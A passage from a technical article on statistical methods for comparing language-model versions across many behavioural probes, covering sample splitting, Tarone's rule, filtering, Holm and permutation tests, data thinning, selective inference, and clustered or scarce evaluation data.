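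- **One half-split.** The mean z in each half is 4.06/√2 = 2.87. The cutoff for the top 20 is about 2.33, which the probe passes with probability 0.71. The threshold for 0.0025 is 2.81, which it passes with probability 0.53. The halves are independent, so the power is 0.71 × 0.53, or about 0.37.
- **Cross-screening.** The threshold for 0.00125 is 3.02, which the probe passes in a given half with probability 0.44. Rejection requires both halves to be above 2.33 and at least one to be above 3.02. The power is 0.71² − (0.71 − 0.44)², or about 0.43.

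The table adds the other designs and two further effect sizes. All the figures are normal approximations.

| Design | Mean z of 3 | Mean z of 4.06 | Mean z of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni for 1,000 probes, all transcripts | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Doubled median, smallest value over many splits | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Cross-screening | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| One half-split | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
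| Doubled median, many splits | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Five folds at α/5 each | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Ten folds at α/10 each | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

An evaluator would need about 10% more transcripts with cross-screening, and about 20% more with a half-split, to match the Bonferroni method's power of 0.50. The half-split therefore has an efficiency of 83%, close to Cox's 80%.

Splitting has less power than the full-sample test because it uses the screening half only to select probes. A probe with a screening z of 5 is treated the same as one with a z of 2.4, since both are in the top 20 and the evaluator then ignores the screening data. The full-sample test uses the evidence from both halves, which increases power more than splitting's milder correction does.

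Tuning does not change the result. The best single split puts about 45% of the transcripts in the screening sample and raises the power from 0.37 to 0.38. This near-even split agrees with simulations cited by Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, where an even split was a good compromise. In their own simulations of regression with variable selection, splitting gave acceptable confidence intervals but was inefficient. Changing k raises the power of cross-screening only slightly, to a peak of about 0.44 when k is between 35 and 50. Testing in order and stopping at the first failure gives a power of about 0.40.

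Cross-screening still has less power than the Bonferroni method when the list of probes is much longer. With 100,000 probes, the Bonferroni threshold rises only to about 5.03, because the tails of the normal distribution are thin. For an effect that the Bonferroni method would detect half the time, cross-screening with k = 20 has a power of about 0.42.

One table by Zhao and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it calculates the power of cross-screening as if the screen had chosen only the real effect. For a randomised comparison with 100 hypotheses and a mean z of 3 in each half, the table gives a power of 83% for cross-screening and 78% for the Bonferroni method. The calculation treats the real effect as chosen if its one-sided p-value in one half is at most 0.05, and then tests it in the other half at 0.025. About five of the 99 true null hypotheses would also pass such a screen. Applying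 the same rule to all 99 would produce about 0.19 false rejections on average, well above the 0.05 that the method allows.

The shortcut, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge and call a small distortion, reverses the ranking here. If the analyst keeps ten hypotheses in each half and corrects for all of them, the power is about 72%, lower than Bonferroni's. The shortcut does not affect their simulations with hidden bias, where cross-screening has a large advantage.

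### When splitting is worth its cost

The full Bonferroni correction needs a complete list of hypotheses, with a test for each, before the evaluator sees the data. Often there is no such list. For example, a researcher or a language model may read the transcripts and propose that the new version apologises more when users mention a deadline. Nobody can count the hypotheses that the reader might have proposed instead, so there is no m to correct for. With a split, the evaluator corrects only for the proposals tested on the estimation half.

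Cross-screening also works with informal choices. Zhao and colleagues note that two co-authors could each explore one half by hand, as long as they did not communicate before fixing their plans. An evaluator who uses a language model to propose hypotheses would need separate sessions for the two halves, with no shared notes.

Splitting can also help an evaluator choose the test itself. Suppose ten related probes for flattery have each changed slightly, with a full-sample mean z of 2, and that their marks are independent. The Bonferroni method has about an 18% chance of detecting any of them. If the evaluator notices the pattern in the screening half, they can add the ten marks into one score. In the estimation half, that score has a mean z of 2/√2 × √10, about 4.5, and passes the threshold for 0.0025 about 95% of the time. The gain would usually be smaller because marks in such a group tend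 to be correlated, and the conclusion would apply only to the combined score, not to any single probe. But listing every possible combination in advance would have produced far more than 1,000 hypotheses.

Choosing each test's direction is a smaller benefit of splitting. In the half-split above, two-sided tests would reduce the power from 0.37 to 0.31. The full-sample comparison has higher power even though it uses two-sided tests on all 1,000 probes, so choosing the direction does not by itself justify a split.

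With plenty of data, splitting may reduce power only slightly. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier study of newborns with 132,786 matched pairs. The researchers used 10% of the pairs for planning and then discarded them, and the better plan more than made up for losing those pairs. Ten per cent of 100 transcripts would be ten, too few to rank 1,000 probes.

A split can also save money when scoring is expensive. Judging 100 transcripts on 1,000 probes takes 100,000 judgements. Judging the first 50 on every probe and the other 50 on only the best 20 takes 51,000. Geneticists have long used such designs, measuring every genetic marker in a first group of people and only the promising markers in a second, as Wasserman and Roeder describe.

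An evaluator who collects data in this way can still use the first-stage data when testing. A joint analysis tests each surviving probe on both halves together, with a threshold adjusted for the selection. In the running example, that threshold is a z of about 4.0, nearly the full Bonferroni value, and the power is about 0.47. Testing the same 20 probes on the second half alone gives a power of 0.37. Skol and co-authors made this comparison for genetic association studies in 2006 and found that joint analysis, despite its stricter threshold, almost always had more power than treating the second stage as a separate replication.

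## Screening on the test data without losing error control

An evaluator can use all 100 transcripts for both screening and testing, provided that the screen uses only features of the data that don't help predict which unchanged probes will appear to have changed by chance. The total number of yeses over both versions usually meets this condition, but the difference between the two versions badly violates it.

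### Probes that cannot reach significance

Because Fisher's exact test takes a probe's total number of yeses as given, the most extreme result is that all of them came from one version. With few yeses, even that is not very unlikely. If a probe has t yeses among the 100 transcripts, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is

2 × C(50, t)/C(100, t),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t transcripts out of n. The last column of the table divides 0.05 by this value, which gives the largest Bonferroni correction that the probe could survive.

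| Yeses in total | Smallest possible p-value | Most tests the evaluator could correct for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | none |
| 6 | 0.027 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0058 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 42 |
| 11 | 0.00053 | 94 |
| 14 | 0.000042 | 1,177 |

The same limits apply to a probe with very few noes. A probe with three yeses can never cause a false rejection at the 0.05 level, so there is no reason to correct for it. In 1990 the statistician R. E. Tarone turned this observation into a rule:

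1. Work out each probe's smallest possible p-value from its total.
2. For K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, count the probes whose smallest possible p-value is at most α/K. Call this count m(K).
3. Stop at the first K for which m(K) is no greater than K.
4. Test the probes counted at that K, each at α/K, and drop the rest.

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 probes have at least 11 yeses and at least 11 noes. At K = 60 the threshold is 0.05/60, or 0.00083, and a probe needs at least 11 of each answer to reach it. So m(60) = 60, and the evaluator corrects for 60 tests instead of 1,000. If fewer than 60 probes meet this condition, the correction is milder still. For the flattery probe, with 10 yeses out of 50 under the old version, the new version needs 27 yeses for significance instead of 31. For a change that the full Bonferroni correction would detect half the time, power is about 0.76 at the new threshold,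 compared with 0.43 for cross-screening.

The proof is the Bonferroni proof with some terms set to zero. When the null hypothesis is true, the chance that a discrete p-value is at or below u equals u only if u is one of the values it can take, and is smaller otherwise (Zhu, 2017). The chance is zero when u is below the smallest attainable value. Given the totals, the dropped probes therefore add nothing to the bound, and the others add at most m(K) × α/K, which is at most α.

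The saving depends on how many behaviours are rare. If every probe has at least 14 yeses and 14 noes, they could all pass the threshold of 0.00005, and the rule drops none. The R function *Tarone.p.adjust*, documented by Zhu, applies the rule to any discrete test, given each p-value and the values it could have taken.

Tarone's rule uses only the smallest attainable p-value of each probe, whereas Zhu and Guo (2017) use the whole null distribution. They prove that their modified Bonferroni and Holm procedures keep strong control under any dependence and have more power than Tarone's approach. The common threshold u can rise as long as the probes' chances, under the null, of a p-value at or below u add up to no more than α. Suppose 60 probes have exactly 11 yeses, 15 have exactly ten, and the rest have very few. At u = 0.0012 the chances add up to 60 × 0.00053 + 15 × 0.0012, which is just under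 0.05. The evaluator can therefore reject a probe whose ten yeses all came from one version, which Tarone's rule would have dropped.

### Filtering on the totals

Tarone's rule removes only probes that cannot reach significance. An evaluator can also drop probes that might have reached it, as long as the filter is not more likely to keep true null hypotheses that have small p-values. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, therefore require the filter statistic to be independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis is false, the two should be correlated, since otherwise the filter would be no better than dropping probes at random.

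Fisher's exact test meets the condition if the filter uses the probe's total. Its p-value is valid for each possible total, so a true null hypothesis that passes the filter is still rejected at the 0.0025 level at most 0.25% of the time. The total also carries some information about real changes. If yeses on the flattery probe rise from 10 to 22, the total is about 32, compared with about 20 if nothing had changed.

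Bourgon and colleagues tested the method on gene activity in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of them with a particular mutation. They removed up to half of the 12,625 genes before comparing the two groups. Removing the genes that varied least across all patients increased the number of discoveries by up to 50% at an FDR threshold of 10%. Removing half at random cut the discoveries by about half. A filter on average activity did worse than no filter once it removed more than a quarter of the genes, because average activity was a poor guide to which genes were active.

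With yes/no marks, filtering on overall variance means keeping the probes whose totals are closest to 50. An evaluator could keep 20 probes, test them on all 100 transcripts and correct for only 20 tests, which was the aim of the 2017 procedure. If the filter keeps a probe that has a power of 0.5 under the full Bonferroni correction, its power rises to 0.85 at the threshold of 0.0025. The filter therefore improves the chance of detection only if it keeps such a probe at least 59% of the time. It will often miss rare but serious misbehaviour, because it drops probes for rare behaviours first.

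### How a filter fails

A filter on the difference between versions fails because it keeps exactly those unchanged probes that look changed by luck. Keeping a probe only if the behaviour is reasonably common in at least one version is a milder form of the same mistake, and is easier to overlook because it seems sensible. Suppose an unchanged probe has ten yeses in total and the filter requires at least eight in one version. Before filtering, the probability of a nine-to-one or ten-to-zero split is 0.016. Only about 9% of such probes pass the filter, and among those the probability is 0.17. Bourgon and colleagues show the same problem with a filter on the higher of two group averages.

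Ignoring the version labels is not always enough to keep error control. Bourgon and colleagues describe an analyst who clusters the samples into two groups without looking at the labels, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes differ strongly between the real groups, the clusters will match those groups, and the filter will select genes by the difference being tested. An evaluator who sorted transcripts by writing style could likewise recover the model version.

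### What family-wise control adds to the condition

If each probe's filter is independent of its own test, each p-value is valid, but FWER control also requires the independence in Guo and Romano to hold for the filter statistics of all the probes together. Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator (2024), in *Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting*, call this complete independence and distinguish it from pairwise independence, which is not enough. They look for pairs of genetic markers that jointly affect a disease, first testing each marker alone and then testing only pairs of the markers that pass. They prove that the two stages are independent in large samples, so they need to correct only for the pairs they test.

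Totals can violate complete independence. Suppose that apologies and hedging each occur in half of all transcripts under both versions, but always together in the new version and never together in the old one. The total for hedging then equals 50, the number of transcripts from the old version, plus the difference between the versions in apologies. A filter on hedging therefore uses the same number as the test on apologies. One such pair would hardly affect the correction, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

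A fixed cutoff, such as "at least 15 yeses and 15 noes", makes the condition easier to meet than selecting a fixed number of probes does, because whether an unchanged probe passes depends only on its own total. Changed probes that pass can only increase the number of tests and so make the threshold stricter. Error control therefore requires only that the unchanged probes have the same joint distribution in both versions. The same holds for Tarone's rule, because extra probes can only raise K.

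The evaluator also has to choose the filter and its cutoff without looking at the test results. Bourgon and colleagues recommend plotting the number of rejections against the cutoff to see whether a filter is useful. An evaluator can use this plot to help plan the next study, but picking the cutoff with the most rejections means selecting on the p-values again.

### Holm's method

Holm's method uses the p-values to shrink the family, removing a probe each time it rejects that probe's null hypothesis. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

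This is valid because the method's first false rejection must occur at a threshold of at most α/m₀, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. All earlier rejections were of false null hypotheses, so there were at most m − m₀ of them, and at least m₀ hypotheses remained. A false rejection therefore requires one of m₀ valid p-values to be at or below α/m₀, which has a probability of at most α. Romano and Wolf (2005) note in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that this holds under any dependence between the p-values.

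Holm's method always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni, but the gain is tiny when few behaviours have changed. After five rejections among 1,000 probes, the threshold rises only from 0.05/1,000 to 0.05/995, and doubling it would take 500 rejections. Guo and Romano prove that the method also works after a valid filter, where each rejection raises the threshold by a larger proportion because fewer probes remain. With 60 probes left, five rejections raise it from 0.00083 to 0.00091.

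### Shuffling the version labels

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible dependence between probes. If many probes measure nearly the same behaviour, the true chance of a false rejection is far below α, and a method that estimates the dependence can use a looser threshold. Westfall and Young's method estimates it by shuffling. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Calculate the Fisher p-value of each probe.
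2. Shuffle the 100 labels "old" and "new" among the transcripts, keeping each transcript's 1,000 marks together. Recalculate all the p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat step 2, say, 9,999 times.
4. For each probe, count the shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the probe's own p-value. Add one to the count and divide by 10,000. Reject the null hypothesis if the result is at most 0.05.
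5. Set the rejected probes aside and repeat step 4 with the smallest p-value among the remaining probes. Continue until a round gives no new rejections.

Statisticians call this a maximum-statistic method because the smallest p-value corresponds to the largest test statistic. The evaluator can reuse the same shuffles in every round.

Keeping each transcript's marks together preserves the correlations between the probes. In the earlier example of 200 independent behaviours with five identical probes for each, the threshold would be about 0.00026, five times the Bonferroni threshold. A change that Bonferroni would detect half the time would then be detected about 66% of the time. The method also provides the benefit of Tarone's rule automatically, since a probe with three yeses never produces a p-value small enough to affect the threshold in any shuffle. Apart from simulation error, the method's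 threshold is never stricter than Tarone's.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) prove that the method is asymptotically optimal among procedures that use a single threshold for all the p-values. As the number of tests grows, it performs as well as using the best threshold one could choose if the dependence between the tests were known.

### What the shuffling assumes

If the versions do not differ at all, the real labelling is equivalent to a random shuffle. Its smallest p-value is then equally likely to have any rank among the 10,000, apart from ties, and has at most a 5% chance of being among the 500 lowest.

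Strong control requires a further argument. At the start of the round in which the method first rejects a true null hypothesis, the family still contains all the true null hypotheses, perhaps with some false ones. Adding hypotheses to a family can only lower its smallest p-value or leave it the same, so the threshold is at least as strict as it would be for the true null hypotheses alone. The FWER is therefore at most α if the shuffles give the right joint distribution for the unchanged probes.

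Westfall and Young ensured this by assuming subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the test statistics for any set of true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Romano and Wolf show that control can hold without this assumption if the thresholds never become looser as the family grows. They also construct a case with neither safeguard, in which a small real effect on the second of two test statistics makes the first extremely noisy. A threshold calculated for the case of no effects controls the FWER only in that case. With the small effect present, the chance of wrongly rejecting the first null hypothesis approaches one half.

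For yes/no marks, equal rates mean equal distributions, so shuffling is exactly valid for any single unchanged probe. It could still be wrong for several probes together, as in the example of apologies and hedging, where the correlation changed but the rates did not. Using equal numbers of transcripts from each version reduces this problem. The true covariance between two differences and the covariance after shuffling then both depend on the average of the two versions' covariances, so for unchanged probes they agree in large samples. With 20 transcripts from one version and 80 from the other, they would generally differ.

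An evaluator can combine shuffling with a filter on the totals. Shuffling leaves every total unchanged, and Bourgon and colleagues show that shuffling after such a filter is still valid. The evaluator can even screen on the difference, if they repeat the whole screen in every shuffle. But the smallest of the 1,000 p-values nearly always passes that screen, so the threshold is close to the one for all 1,000 probes.

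### Splitting each observation

Sample splitting gives each transcript to one half or the other. Data thinning instead splits each observation into two independent parts, one for choosing hypotheses and one for testing them. It works for a measurement Y that is normal with an unknown mean μ and a known variance σ². The analyst draws random noise with mean zero and variance σ²/4 and calculates

Y/2 + noise and Y/2 − noise.

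Each part has mean μ/2 and variance σ²/2, and the two are independent even though they add up to Y. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to many other distributions and shows that sample splitting is a special case.

Thinning is useful where sample splitting is unavailable, for instance in a time series. Dharamshi and colleagues looked for days when the variability of wind speed in an Irish town changed. When they found and tested the change points on the same data, nearly half were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with three of 53 after thinning.

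Dharamshi and colleagues prove that a single yes/no mark cannot be thinned. Suppose the mark is the sum of two independent parts, neither of which is constant. If one part can be a or b, with a < b, and the other can be c or d, with c < d, then their sum can be a + c, a + d or b + d. These are three different values, but a mark has only two. A further theorem shows that no other way of combining the parts avoids this problem.

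Thinning a count of yeses has no advantage over splitting the transcripts, because the two are equivalent. To thin the 22 yeses out of 50, the evaluator would draw 25 of the 50 marks at random and count the yeses among them. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) uses this kind of thinning where only totals are available, such as the number of pupils in a school who passed a test.

Thinning each probe's count separately would be worse than splitting the transcripts. The two parts would be independent for any one probe, but the testing part for flattery would include transcripts that helped to rank unearned agreement. The 2024 paper *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* makes a related criticism of thinning for gene counts, that it treats one variable at a time and ignores correlations between variables.

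### Adding noise to the marks

Data fission allows the two parts of the data to be dependent. The analyst chooses hypotheses on one part and tests them using the distribution of the other part given the first. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) recommends using independent parts where they exist and dependent parts only where they do not, as with yes/no marks.

An evaluator could make a noisy copy of the data by flipping each mark with a probability of 0.2, and rank the probes on the copy. A yes on the copy multiplies the odds that the original is a yes by four, and a no divides them by four. If flattery has not changed between the two versions, the resulting odds are the same for both. The evaluator can therefore compare the two versions' original marks separately among those the copy shows as yes and those it shows as no.

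This works for a probe that is independent of the others, but not for correlated probes. Suppose eleven probes all measure flattery and always agree. The evaluator sees eleven noisy copies of the same mark, and their majority vote is wrong only about 1% of the time. The evaluator can therefore recover almost all the original marks during screening, which leaves almost no new information for the test. A valid analysis would need the distribution of each mark given the noisy copies for all 1,000 probes, which nobody can estimate from 100 transcripts.

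Recent work has not removed this obstacle. In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues report that researchers have applied fission to yes/no data in logistic regression and in networks, but they warn that inference from the conditional distribution can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software does not handle it. For binomial counts, *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) finds that fission produces a complicated distribution that would be very hard to use.

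Thinning and fission also depend on having the right model for the data. Neufeld and colleagues tried several methods on 1,000 genes in blood cells of a single type, where real differences should be rare. They grouped the cells into two clusters and tested each gene for a difference between the clusters. Thinning gave better p-values than using the same data for both steps, but these were still too small, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distributions.

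### Conditioning on the choice

With conditional selective inference, the evaluator chooses probes by their differences on the full data and then corrects each p-value for that selection. The corrected p-value is the probability that a probe with no real change would show a difference at least this large, given that the screen selected it.

Suppose the probes are independent and their z-statistics are normal. The evaluator keeps the 20 probes with the largest absolute z, and the 21st largest is 2.33. An unchanged probe exceeds 2.33 in absolute value about 2% of the time, so the corrected p-value of a chosen probe is its ordinary p-value divided by 0.02. To pass the threshold of 0.0025 for 20 tests, the ordinary p-value must be at most 0.0025 × 0.02 = 0.00005. This is the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests, so correcting for the screen cancels the power gained by testing fewer probes.

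The result can be much worse if many behaviours have changed. If the 21st probe has a z of 6.0, a chosen probe with a z of 6.5 gets a corrected p-value of about 0.04 and fails the threshold. Its ordinary p-value is below one in a billion, so the plain Bonferroni correction would easily reject its null hypothesis. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same weakness in confidence intervals, which become extremely wide when the chosen candidate scored only slightly higher than the others.

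In return, the method gives a guarantee that holds for the particular choice made. In the simulation with one real winner, Neufeld and colleagues found that Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the chosen candidate's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate came first. A conditional interval would keep its stated rate whichever candidate came first, which matters to a reader who sees only the chosen result.

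Two variants waste less information. Data carving chooses hypotheses on part of the data, then tests them on all of it, conditional on the choice. It has more power than sample splitting. Randomised selective inference adds a little noise to the data before choosing hypotheses, which prevents extremely wide confidence intervals. Both methods need a new calculation for each selection rule, and software for data carving is not generally available.

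All these conditional methods require a selection rule that the evaluator can write down exactly, so they cannot correct for someone reading transcripts and following hunches. They also usually require normally distributed data when the sample is small. Even in regression, where the theory is well developed, Kammer and colleagues found that the confidence intervals fell short of their stated coverage in some scenarios, although they still recommend the method for most uses of the Lasso. With 1,000 correlated yes/no probes and 100 transcripts, the assumptions would be much harder to defend.

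The table lists what each method may use to screen or set its threshold. The last three methods control the FWER only if the evaluator also corrects for the k probes chosen.

| Method | What it may look at | What it controls | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarone's rule | Each probe's total number of yeses | FWER, strongly | Exact tests that stay valid given the totals of all unchanged probes |
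| Independent filtering, then Bonferroni or Holm | Totals or other summaries that ignore the versions | FWER, strongly | Each true null's test is independent of all the filter statistics; filter fixed in advance |
| Holm | All the p-values | FWER, strongly | Valid p-values, under any dependence |
| Maximum statistic with shuffled labels | All the data, including correlations | FWER, strongly | Unchanged probes have the same joint distribution in both versions |
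| Data thinning | One of two independent parts of each observation | Errors given the choice | A known family of distributions; impossible for a single yes/no mark |
| Data fission | A noisy copy of the data | Errors given the choice | A usable distribution of the data given the noisy copies of all probes |
| Conditional selective inference | The differences, through a fixed rule | Errors given the choice | A known joint distribution, usually normal |

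## Applying the tests to prompts, models and judges

In the running example every transcript comes from a separate conversation, and all the proofs so far rely on the transcripts being independent. Transcripts in real evaluations often aren't independent, because a developer may write ten scenarios and generate five variants of each, sample the same prompt several times, or score every turn of a long conversation. Transcripts that share a source tend to resemble one another, so they form a cluster, and the whole cluster is the independent unit.

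### Counting independent units

The cost of clustering depends on the number of transcripts per cluster, c, and on ρ, the correlation between two marks from the same cluster. Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by about

1 + (c − 1)ρ.

With ten scenarios, five variants of each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 50 transcripts carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

The effect can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Because ρ was about 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Coding tasks from the same software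 repository were far less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04.

An evaluator who ignores clusters gets standard errors that are too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, in which the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on how strong the clustering was. This matters most at strict thresholds. If the same understatement applied to the difference between two versions, testing 1,000 unchanged probes at 0.00005 would produce on average about 4 false rejections with a ratio of 1.4 and about 53 with a ratio of 2.1, instead of 0.05. Fisher's exact test has the same weakness because it treats every transcript as a separate unit.

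The evaluator also has to keep clusters whole when splitting the data. The earlier example had ten scenarios with five variants each, ρ = 0.3, and different scenarios for the two versions. If the evaluator splits those variants at random, both halves contain nearly every scenario, and an unchanged probe's differences in the two halves have a correlation of about 0.5. A probe that ranks high because of which scenarios happened to be drawn will probably look changed in the estimation sample too. Splitting by scenario removes this correlation.

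The two parts of a split can share a source that is easy to miss. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates separately within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both parts. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and between 28 and 37 of the questions in the first part also appeared in the second. Splitting by original question barely changed the results for average scores. But for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, interval coverage fell from 80% to 76% in the most clustered design. Some of that drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions to learn from.

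A test that shuffles version labels must move whole clusters too, which limits how small a p-value can get. With five equally sized scenarios per version, the smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.008, the same as with five single transcripts. The evaluator needs at least six scenarios per version to get below 0.0025, and at least nine to get below 0.00005. Resampling whole clusters to estimate uncertainty is also unreliable when there are few of them. In Qiu's study, 95% intervals made this way covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one.

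### Shared transcripts or separate prompts for each probe

In the running example, the judge scores the same transcripts on all 1,000 probes. The evaluator must therefore use the same split of the transcripts for every probe, and not put a transcript in the screening sample for flattery but in the estimation sample for unearned agreement. Dropping a probe saves judging costs but does not free any transcripts for the remaining probes.

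Other evaluations have a separate prompt set for each behaviour, such as 50 prompts that invite flattery and 50 that ask for harmless help. The evaluator splits each set separately. If the sets share no sources, the probes' results are independent and Bonferroni's bound is nearly exact. For example, 1,000 independent tests at 0.00005 give an FWER of up to 0.049, compared with the bound of 0.05. Estimating the dependence between probes by shuffling helps when they share transcripts, but it gains almost nothing here.

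Screening is much more useful in this second layout, because the evaluator can use the prompts saved on dropped probes to test the remaining ones. Suppose the evaluator can collect 100,000 transcripts for 1,000 probes. With 100 transcripts per probe and a full Bonferroni correction, the power to detect a changed probe with a mean z of 4.06 is 0.50. The evaluator could instead collect 90 transcripts per probe, keep the top 20 probes, and divide the remaining 10,000 transcripts among them. The changed probe reaches the top 20 about 94% of the time, and with 500 new transcripts it is then almost certain to pass the threshold for 20 tests, so power rises to about 0.94 with the same total number of transcripts. With shared transcripts, splitting the same data had less power than testing every probe.

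### The same prompts for both versions

If both versions answer the same 50 prompts, the evaluator can compare their answers prompt by prompt. This removes the variation that arises because some prompts elicit more flattery than others. The unit is now the prompt with both of its answers, so a split has to keep the two answers together. It should still keep prompts from the same template together, since a change may be larger on some templates than on others.

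For yes/no marks the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. If the behaviour is equally common in both versions, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Take the flattery counts of 10 and 22 out of 50:

| Both flatter | Only the old version | Only the new version | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 0.023 |
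| 8 | 2 | 14 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 0.0005 |

Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.018 in all three cases. Pairing helps when the versions tend to flatter on the same prompts, and does little when their answers are unrelated. The smallest possible p-value with d disagreements is 2/2ᵈ, so a probe needs at least 16 disagreements to reach 0.00005. An evaluator can apply Tarone's rule to the number of disagreements, as they would to the total number of yeses in unpaired data.

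Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Pairing the results by question reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The same five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant at 0.05 with or without pairing, but only three of them remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

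### New samples and new prompts

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator can get new data by running the old prompts again. Given the prompts, the new answers are independent of the old ones, so a test on them is a valid test of whether the versions differ on those prompts. That may be all a developer needs for a fixed set of regression tests, but it is not enough to show that the new version flatters users more in general.

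To see why, treat the prompts as a random draw from a wider population, as Mandujano Reyes does with questions. If the true difference between versions varies from prompt to prompt with variance τ², and sampling noise adds a variance of σ² to one comparison, then the average over n prompts with R samples each has a variance of

τ²/n + σ²/(nR).

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. The new version might flatter more when users share poems and less when they share business plans, with no change overall. If the 50 prompts happen to contain many poems, every re-run on those prompts will show an increase in flattery.

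Screening makes this worse because it picks the probes with the most lopsided samples of prompts. Suppose 1,000 independent behaviours are unchanged on average, but their true differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The evaluator runs 50 prompts 20 times on each version, keeps the 20 probes with the largest differences, and repeats the run on the same prompts. If the behaviours occur at rates near one half, more than 15 of the 20 probes would pass the threshold for 20 tests on average. Each rejection would be wrong about the behaviour, which is unchanged on average, even though the versions do differ on those 50 prompts.

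A claim about a kind of behaviour therefore needs new prompts in the estimation sample, and the test has to treat prompts, not sampled responses, as its units. The new prompts also have to come from the population the claim is about, because fifty more prompts from the same template mostly provide evidence about that template.

### When fresh data are cheap

An evaluator can often write or generate new prompts and collect another few hundred transcripts in an afternoon, whereas a second sample may be impossible in the biomedical studies behind the 2017 procedure. When new transcripts are available, the simplest design is to rank the probes on all the existing transcripts, fix a list of 20, and test those 20 once on the new ones. The single-split proof applies to this design, and the evaluator does not have to divide the original data or pool folds.

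Screening can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. For a probe with a mean z of 4.06 on the first 100 transcripts, collecting 100 more transcripts, judging them on all 1,000 probes and applying the full Bonferroni correction to the combined data gives a power of about 0.95, but takes 100,000 further judgements. Collecting 200 more transcripts and judging them only on the 20 probes that did best gives about the same power with 4,000 judgements.

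Some data remain scarce. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several benchmarks that would be expensive to extend. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million because law students and experienced attorneys had to annotate it. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions, and each attempt can be long and costly. Human grading also limits how much data can be collected, even when the transcripts cost almost nothing.

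With data this scarce, testing every probe on all of it is usually better than splitting, unless there is no fixed list of probes.

### Small samples and far tails

Scarce data also make the p-values less reliable. Many standard tests rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. They generated 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point.

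A held-out fold with five transcripts per version will often have this problem. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of transcripts, there is a 35% chance that all ten transcripts are marked no. The standard error calculated within the fold is then zero, even though the fold contains very little information.

Strict thresholds add to the problem even if the scores themselves are exactly normal, because the standard error is only an estimate. The table shows the true rate of false rejection when an evaluator compares two equal groups and uses normal thresholds:

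| Intended rate | True rate, 50 per version | True rate, 5 per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0032 | 0.017 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00010 | 0.0037 |

When p-values come from a normal approximation and each version has only five transcripts, the false positive rate is less than twice the target at the ordinary 0.05 level, but more than 70 times the target at the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests (0.00005). A t-test would correct this error for normally distributed scores, but yes/no marks need an exact test. For example, if a behaviour occurs in none of 50 old transcripts and 13 of 50 new ones, the usual normal calculation gives a p-value of 0.00003, which is below the Bonferroni threshold, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.0001, which is above it.

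Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, or Wilson's interval for a single success rate, and regard Fisher's exact test as too conservative. Their advice suits an evaluator who wants an accurate error bar, but they measured coverage averaged over a range of true rates. FWER control requires the test of each true null hypothesis to be valid at the behaviour's actual rate, so a conservative exact test is safer. They acknowledge the objection that the central limit theorem works well with enough data, but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes reliable.

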